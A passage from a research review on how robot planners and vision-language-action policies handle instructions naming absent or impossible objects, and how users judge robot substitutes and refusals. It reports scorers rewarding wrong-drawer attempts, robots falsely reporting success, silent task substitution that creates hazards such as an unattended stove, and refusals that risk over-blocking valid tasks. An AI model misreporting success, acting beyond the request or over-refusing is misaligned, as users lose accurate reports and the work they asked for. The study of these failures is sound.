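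None of the 30 instructions was impossible, either. Pigey's tools let it declare a task done but not ask a question or report that an object is missing. If there had been no doll, it might have kept lifting things until it ran out of steps. Pigey shows how to avoid declining too early, but a complete system would also need something like VLN-NF's NOT-FOUND.

In simulation, Pigey raised π0.5's average success on LIBERO-PRO, which changes LIBERO's scenes and tasks, from 12.8% to 53.3%. The improvement was largest where the task had changed, from 1% to 80% in one group, and smallest in a group with rearranged scenes, from 38% to 44%. Average success was at least 44.3% with each of the seven models tested as the planner, including one tested at three levels of reasoning effort. But Pigey also had separate programs for grasping and placing, which π0.5 on its own did not, so the improvement can't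 all be attributed to the loop. The tasks were also feasible, so the results show that a planner can get the robot to the named object more often, but not what it would do if that object were missing.

### Where to look for something to drink

A request such as "I'm thirsty" names no object, so the robot has to decide what to look for as well as where. *Affordance-Aware Interactive Decision-Making and Execution for Ambiguous Instructions* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2026) presents AIDE, which combines slow reasoning by GPT-5 with a fast search through stored examples of instructions and suitable tools. If a likely object is visible but unclear, the robot moves closer. If nothing suitable is visible, AIDE picks a place where a suitable object might be, such as the fridge.

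AIDE planned correctly for 83% of 200 test cases with generated images and 88% of 200 with real ones. When the tool wasn't detectable in the image, it succeeded in 64% and 65% of cases, compared with 12% and 10% for GPT-5 alone. These figures measure whether AIDE chose a sensible place to look, since a still image can't show whether the object was there.

A real robot also carried out six requests. In two of them it located a Coke in the fridge and tape in a drawer, but the researchers left out the final grasp. The reported accuracy of over 95% is the share of camera frames that AIDE handled correctly, so it doesn't measure how often AIDE would complete such requests. AIDE is good evidence that robots can search sensibly for unnamed objects, but not that they can tell when a kitchen has nothing to drink.

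### When the scene or the orders change

An instruction can become faulty after the robot has accepted it. In one of Pigey's tasks, the robot had to put a doll on an empty plate, or in an empty bowl if no plate was empty. While it was carrying the doll, someone dropped an object onto the plate. Pigey switched to the bowl in four of five attempts. A robot that checked the plate only at the start would have had no reason to change its plan.

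Users also change their minds or add requests. *CIRRA* (Zhang, Nan and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that fits new instructions into ongoing work. It can merge the new steps with current ones that happen in the same place, queue them for later, interrupt the current task or ask a question. Each step already in the plan has a label that determines whether the robot can stop at once, at the next safe point or only at the end.

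CIRRA keeps the existing steps in order and looks for a place to insert the new ones. A language model rejects combinations that conflict, for example because they require an object to be in two different states. The new steps can then go later in the plan. This lets the robot postpone an instruction as well as follow or decline it, which is useful because some instructions that conflict with the scene now will be feasible in ten minutes.

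To test CIRRA, Zhang and colleagues wrote 120 household situations. Many were paired so that the requests were nearly identical but the robot was at a different stage of its work. CIRRA chose the intended response in 74.2% of the situations, compared with 59.2% for a language model that picked one of the four responses directly. With a larger language model, the scores were 91.6% and 87.5%, so CIRRA's advantage shrinks as models improve.

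CIRRA scored 100% when it received a correct breakdown of each request. The intended responses follow the same rules CIRRA applies, which makes the score less impressive. One rule is to ask whenever the action or its location is unclear, without trying to infer it. A household robot that did this would often ask about things it could have learned by looking.

On a humanoid robot, CIRRA chose the intended response in 95.6% of 125 trials, excluding those with failed grasps. It always interrupted the current step at the right moment, while the other planners did so at most 51.6% of the time. The other planners didn't use the interruption labels, so the difference in timing mainly shows that the labels are useful.

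### Checks that pass too easily

Looking again helps only if the robot can recognize what it sees, and an instruction can distort its judgement. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PVFH-Bench*, asked models four kinds of question about 258 ordinary photographs. One shows a newspaper but no magazine. The averages cover ten models, five of which also ran in a reasoning mode:

| Question | Example | Correct |
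|---|---|---|
| Is an object that is present there? | "Is the newspaper in the image?" | 97.4% |
| Is an absent lookalike there? | "Is the magazine in the image?" | 77.8% |
| Where is an unrelated absent object? | "Is the television in the upper or lower half?" | 72.8% |
| Where is the absent lookalike? | "Is the magazine in the upper or lower half?" | 43.5% |

For the five models tested with and without reasoning, reasoning lowered accuracy on the last kind of question from 60.9% to 40.2%. In one case, a model described "a newspaper or a large magazine", then ignored the newspaper and gave the magazine's position. In another, a model correctly concluded that there was no licence plate, but decided that it had to answer anyway and chose a nearby sign.

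"Bring me the magazine" presupposes a magazine in the same way, so a robot might well bring the newspaper. The test didn't use robot scenes, and its questions pushed the models to choose between two positions, so the error rates may not carry over. Still, in more than two-thirds of the reasoning models' errors on the last kind of question, the same model had correctly denied that the lookalike was there when asked directly. This suggests that a planner should check whether an object is present before trying to locate it.

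As a related safeguard, Pigey's planner can pick up only objects on the detector's latest list. It also doesn't give the detector the target's name, because the detector would often attach that name to whatever object stands out.

The check at the end of a task can fail as well. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied Robometer, a model that scores a robot's attempts from camera images and the instruction. The robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet but sometimes opened the upper one. Robometer scored a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. When the failure was opening the wrong drawer, this fell to 53.9%, barely better than chance. In a related test, Robometer at its usual threshold for success accepted 89% of wrong-drawer attempts but only 73% of correct ones.

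Robometer detected that a drawer had opened, but its output depended little on which one. If a user asked for the middle drawer and it was locked, a robot relying on Robometer could open the upper drawer and report success, and the user would not learn that the middle drawer was locked.

Such errors also spread when developers use the scores for training. On a real robot, policies trained with Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials, up from 8.3% before training. Policies trained with the simulator's own record of success did so in 10.0%. Luo and colleagues reduced Robometer's figure to 10.8% by having the simulator return every object the instruction didn't name to its original position before Robometer scored the images. Attempts that opened the wrong drawer then scored below the average for all attempts. A robot in a home can't use this method to check its own work, because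 it has no simulator state to reset.

Pigey's checks were much more reliable, with only two false reports of success in 150 attempts. Its gripper sensor detects empty grasps but can't distinguish a doll from a computer mouse. To distinguish objects, Pigey depends on the same kind of visual judgement that failed in PVFH-Bench.

### How much searching the user has authorised

A robot that can open and move things could search almost indefinitely, so it matters which kinds of search the instruction permits. Turning a camera disturbs nothing. A request for a mug from the kitchen surely permits the robot to open the kitchen cupboards, as a person would, but it doesn't obviously permit opening a guest's backpack. In one *ActiveScale* (2026) task, the robot has to take a bottle out of a backpack, and it succeeds if the bottle ends up standing on the table, regardless of whose backpack it is.

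The same problem arises when the robot clears an obstacle. Pigey's tests normally require the robot to leave other objects alone, but in the occupied-cup task it has to remove whatever is inside the cup, which is harmless if that is a computer mouse but not if it is somebody's coffee.

A reasonable default is to search the place the user named and move only things the robot can easily put back. The robot should ask before it opens anything private or disturbs another person's belongings. It should also ask when a search would take long, because the user may know the answer and asking would often be quicker. With GPT-4o, ROAM travelled more than twice as far inside the rooms as with GPT-3.5, but the share of attempts in which it reached the room and answered correctly rose by only 3.8 percentage points.

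The robot should then restore what it disturbed, whether or not it found the object. In ActiveScale's drawer task, taking out the object counts as a success only if the robot also closes the drawer.

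## Correcting the instruction or offering a substitute

When a robot can't carry out an instruction, it can often do something more useful than refuse. If a user asks it to close the safe and the table holds only a jar, it can reply, "I see no safe. Do you mean the jar?" This is a *correction*, because the robot assumes that the description is wrong and suggests what the user may have meant. If the user wants Earl Grey and the box is empty, the robot can ask whether green tea would do. This is an *offered substitute*, because the user meant Earl Grey and would be settling for something else. The robot should remember a yes to the jar as what the user wanted, but a yes to green tea as a compromise, since the user will probably want Earl Grey again tomorrow.

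In a *silent substitution*, the robot closes the jar or brews the green tea without telling the user. Its movements may be identical to those it would make after an offer. The difference is whether the user learns of the change and can stop it:

| What the robot does | When the user learns of the change | Whether the user can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Asks and waits | Beforehand | Yes |
| Announces the change and starts | As it begins | Yes, if they hear it and react in time |
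| Explains afterwards | When it is done | No, but they may be able to undo it |
| Substitutes silently | When they notice, if they do | No |

Robot policies that can't speak often substitute a different task without warning. *OGAM* (2026) reports a test of OpenVLA on 87 generated instructions, most of them infeasible. In 43 episodes, the policy carried out or visibly attempted a task from its training instead. In 13 episodes, it created a hazard that the instruction hadn't called for. In one of these, the robot was told to put a rack in the stove, but it turned the stove on and left it unattended.

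A silent substitution can also invalidate the next instruction. *RationalVLA* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the RoboFlamingo policy received an instruction about an orange block that wasn't there, so it picked up the red block instead and put it in a cabinet. The next instruction, to lift the red block from the table, would have been valid if the robot had done nothing.

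A robot can report a change only if it notices that something is wrong, and an obvious obstacle seems to help it notice. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested software agents that operate a phone for a user. The agents asked 2.3 times as many questions when the option the user normally preferred was unavailable. When a request merely left something out, they often guessed, or accepted whatever the app had filled in without treating it as a choice.

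### Training a policy to object

Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues (2025), in *Do What?*, trained a VLA to correct its user, with a method called Instruct-Verify-and-Act, or IVA. They started from LLARVA, a VLA that generates its movements with a language model, so the same model can also write a sentence. They then added two kinds of false instruction to its training data:

- *Plausible.* The instruction names an absent object that resembles one in the scene. For "close the blue safe", the model should answer that it sees no safe and ask whether the user means the jar.
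- *Absurd.* The instruction makes no sense in the scene, such as "open the top elephant". The model should report that there is no elephant and end the exchange.

The training data came from RLBench, a collection of simulated tasks, with 800 episodes per task. About 65% of the episodes contained plausible false instructions, but only at a tenth of their steps, and about 20% contained absurd ones. The rest of the data paired valid instructions with the recorded movements, so the model continued to train on ordinary tasks.

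Hsieh and colleagues ran 25 episodes of each of nine tasks, with a valid and a false instruction for each episode. A program checked whether the model's reply accepted the instruction. If the model accepted a valid instruction, the simulator then checked whether the robot completed the task. If the false instruction was absurd, the model had to refuse explicitly. If it was plausible, the model had to pick out the right object, and any attempt at the impossible action scored zero. The overall score is the average of success on valid instructions and detection of false ones.

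| | IVA | LLARVA |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible false instructions detected | 100% | 0% |
| Absurd false instructions detected | 95.6% | 0% |
| Valid tasks completed | 42.7% | 38.7% |
| Overall score | 70.2% | 19.3% |

Hsieh and colleagues report 97.8% for absurd instructions, but that figure is the average over both kinds of instruction. Their results for absurd instructions average 95.6% across the nine tasks.

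IVA's overall score was about 51 points higher than LLARVA's. About 49 of those points come from detection, where LLARVA scored zero on every task because nobody had trained it to object. The scoring also favours objecting, since a robot that objected to every instruction would score 50%, far above LLARVA. On the jar task, IVA scored exactly 50% without closing any jars. Its 4-point advantage on valid tasks could be due to chance, although it suggests that learning to object did little harm to the robot's other skills.

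Hsieh and colleagues don't report how often IVA raised false alarms by questioning valid instructions. A false alarm and a dropped block both count as failures on a valid task, so the results give only an upper limit on the false-alarm rate. IVA completed 92% of the valid block-sliding tasks, so it questioned at most 8% of them. It took the meat off the grill in only 16% of attempts, so the false-alarm rate on that task could be as high as 84%.

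The test may also have been easier than it looks, because its false instructions were made in the same way as those in training, for the same nine tasks. None of these tasks involves closing a safe, so "close the blue safe" was wrong in every scene. IVA could have learned to object to such instructions from their wording alone, and so could Wu and colleagues' fine-tuned model.

The corrections were easy to guess as well, because the right suggestion was always the object from the original task. In one published example, the model fails to find a tree and asks whether the user means the jar, which someone asking for a tree almost certainly doesn't. IVA also has no explicit way to handle a longer dialogue, so the user learns of the proposed change, but rejecting it has no defined effect.

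### A learned way to refuse

Song and colleagues gave their model, RationalVLA, a way to refuse but not to suggest anything else. They built a set of about 14,400 faulty instructions called RAMA, which covers more kinds of fault than IVA's data:

| Category | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | No object has that colour or texture | "Open the red drawer" |
| Physical | No object has that shape or size | "Lift the red triangle block" |
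| Semantic | The object is absent | "Push the red computers to the right" |
| Motion | The arm can't make the movement | "Tie the red block" |
| Safety | Obeying could cause harm | "Insert the red block into the LED socket" |
| Out of context | The request is nonsense | "Summon a thunderstorm inside the room" |

RationalVLA consists of a vision-language model and a motor model. The vision-language model takes the instruction and an image, then generates a short reply containing a marker for either acting or rejecting. If the marker is for acting, the program passes the vision-language model's internal representation of it to the motor model as the goal. If the marker is for rejecting, the motor model receives a row of zeros, which stops the arm. Song and colleagues first trained the vision-language model with the motor model frozen, then trained both together. Faulty instructions made up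 30% of the data.

Their main test starts with a faulty instruction, followed by five valid tasks in unfamiliar wording. It doesn't score the response to the faulty instruction, only how many of the five tasks the robot then completes in a row. They also ran the five tasks without the faulty instruction:

| System | Tasks completed, no faulty instruction | Tasks completed after a faulty instruction |
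|---|---|---|
| Motor model alone | 1.42 | 0.88 |
| RoboFlamingo | 1.25 | 1.18 |
| GPT-4o decides whether to run the motor model | 1.42 | 1.30 |
| RationalVLA | 2.48 | 2.26 |

RationalVLA did best both with and without a faulty instruction, leading the GPT-4o system by about one task in each case. Its lead therefore seems to come mainly from understanding unfamiliar wording. The faulty instruction lowered RationalVLA's score by 0.22 tasks and the GPT-4o system's by 0.12, so this test is no evidence that the learned rejection works better than asking GPT-4o first. The test also wouldn't penalize a robot that responded to the faulty instruction by fumbling harmlessly.

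The results on a real arm have the same limitation. The robot received an instruction it couldn't carry out, such as lifting a watermelon that was absent or out of reach, and then a valid task. RationalVLA succeeded in 80.0% of these trials, compared with 8.3% for the GPT-4o system and none for the motor model alone. But when there was no faulty instruction and the valid task was oddly worded ("Elevate the Citrullus lanatus specimen"), RationalVLA succeeded in 85.0% of trials and each alternative in 16.7%.

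False alarms are less of a concern with RationalVLA than with IVA. In simulation with familiar wording, RationalVLA completed the first task in 95.7% of sequences, so it wrongly rejected at most 4.3% of the first instructions. With unfamiliar wording, it could have rejected up to 19.1%.

Unlike IVA, RationalVLA makes an explicit decision that controls the arm, and it covers impossible movements and dangerous requests as well as missing objects. But the replies in its training data consist of "Sorry, I can not" followed by the instruction, so the user learns that the robot has refused but not why. IVA's reply names the missing object and suggests another, which the user can accept or reject. A household robot needs both RationalVLA's control over the arm and IVA's more informative replies.

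### Successors from 2026

Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Leap-VLA*, come closer to combining them. They trained the robot to stay still when given a false instruction, which they made by pairing LIBERO-Goal's kitchen with a command from another part of LIBERO that named an object absent from the scene. After this training, there was still motion in about 41% of the video frames from rollouts with a false instruction. They got the robot to stay still by also training the model to describe the scene and judge whether it matched the instruction.

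A gate built on this judgement can block the robot's movements. The first version blocked every valid task because it had learned to recognize the kitchen, where all the mismatches in its training data, but none of the valid examples, came from. The team then added valid kitchen instructions to the data and reduced the weight of the extra training so that it no longer disturbed the movements. After these changes, the gate blocked 166 of 180 mismatches and let through all 20 valid attempts. With only 20 valid attempts, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 14%.

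This is a better result than Jang and colleagues got from training on empty and nonsense text, which didn't stop their policy when an object was absent. The false instructions in *Leap-VLA* probably worked better because they look like ordinary commands. Whenever the gate blocked a false instruction, its written reason also correctly named the missing objects. The robot could pass that reason on to the user, although the system doesn't yet propose an alternative.

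Developers can instead write rules about substitutes into a planner's prompt. In *CarryOn*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) forbid their planner to replace an object the user has named, on the grounds that a missing object is easy to correct but a wrong one can't be undone later. If the robot has no suitable skill, the planner must tell the user what is missing. Its message to the user must also describe the same act as the command it sends to the policy.

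The planner has more freedom when the user names only a goal. If a vegetarian says "Serve me food", the robot can look for a carrot, and if it finds meat instead, it should change its plan. Under its prompt, the planner should prefer an allowed alternative to refusing. This distinction is sensible because a user who asks for "food", unlike one who asks for "the carrot", leaves the choice to the robot.

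### How people receive substitutes and refusals

Bringing the wrong thing annoys people, and apologising afterwards repairs little of the damage. Lee, Kiesler and colleagues (2010), in *Gracefully Mitigating Breakdowns in Robotic Services*, showed 317 people a story about Chris, who has a knee injury and asks a robot for a Coke. The robot either brings a Coke or mistakes a Sprite for one. Participants rated how satisfied Chris would be, from 1 to 5:

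| What happens | Satisfaction | Willingness to use the robot again |
|---|---|---|
| The robot brings a Coke | 4.64 | 4.61 |
| It brings a Sprite and just says "OK" when told | 2.16 | 2.66 |
| It apologises | 2.46 | 3.06 |
| It gives Chris the Sprite for free | 2.68 | 2.99 |
| It offers to go back and look again | 2.36 | 3.12 |

Warning Chris beforehand that the cans might be hard to tell apart made the robot seem more competent but barely raised satisfaction. The study didn't include a robot that found no Coke and asked whether a Sprite would do, though that comparison would be the most useful to a designer. The Sprite in the study was also a mistake, and people might judge a deliberate, sensible substitute more kindly.

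Lee, Praveena and Mutlu (2024), in *REX*, studied deliberate substitutes. They gave 162 people stories in which a robot couldn't do as it was told. In one, a user wants the groceries on the kitchen counter, but another member of the household is painting it, so the robot puts them on the table. Each participant judged four versions of one story:

| What the robot does | Responses calling it appropriate |
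|---|---|
| Nothing, with no explanation | 24.6% |
| Substitutes and names the type of problem | 47.5% |
| Substitutes and explains the problem | 67.9% |
| Substitutes and explains both the problem and its choice | 76.5% |

The robot does the same thing in the last three versions, so the rise from 47.5% to 76.5% comes from the explanation. The figures don't show that people prefer a substitute to a refusal, because the robot that did nothing also gave no explanation. A robot that put the groceries down and said "Someone is painting the counter" might have scored well too.

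Approval also depended heavily on what the substitute was. Only 11% of participants objected to leaving the groceries on the table. But 65% objected when a robot that couldn't walk the dogs opened the back door for them instead, which could have let them run off. And 51.9% objected when a robot that couldn't reach the garden filled a vase with flowers from another vase, which left the user with an empty vase to fill. In a follow-up with a physical robot, five of the eight people who saw stories involving a safety risk wanted it not to attempt a substitute by itself.

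A refusal can have the wrong tone. Jackson, Williams and Smith (2020) cite earlier findings that people consider a robot too harsh, and like it less, if its refusal is out of proportion to what was wrong with the command. Those findings concern immoral commands, but they plausibly apply to mistaken ones too. A user who asks for a missing mug has done nothing wrong, so "I can't see a mug here" is enough.

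### When the robot need not wait for an answer

Waiting for an answer delays the task, and some substitutions are too trivial to justify the delay. If the user asks for tea and the usual brand has run out, the robot can say "We're out of the usual one, so I'm using this" and make it with another brand of the same kind. The user probably cares more about having tea than about the brand, and can object while the kettle boils. *CarryOn*'s ban on replacing a named object is too strict here, since the worst outcome is a wasted tea bag.

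The user may not hear a robot announce a change, so the robot should go ahead only if it would be acceptable for the user to find out afterwards. Another brand of black tea would be acceptable. A herbal tea may not be if the user wanted the caffeine, and a tea containing something the user is allergic to would not be.

If a robot can't find the medicine it was asked for, it shouldn't bring a different one, however similar the box looks, because the user may find out too late. Even another brand of the same drug can come in a different strength. The robot shouldn't suggest a replacement either, because asking "Shall I bring this one instead?" implies that it has judged the other medicine suitable. It should report that the medicine is missing, read out the labels of what is there if asked, and leave the choice to the user or a pharmacist.

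If the user's own mug is in the dishwasher, the robot needs more than the user's approval to take a colleague's, because that mug isn't the user's to lend. This is true even though borrowing it would do little harm, most of which washing it afterwards would undo. The robot should offer a shared mug, wash the user's own, or ask the colleague.
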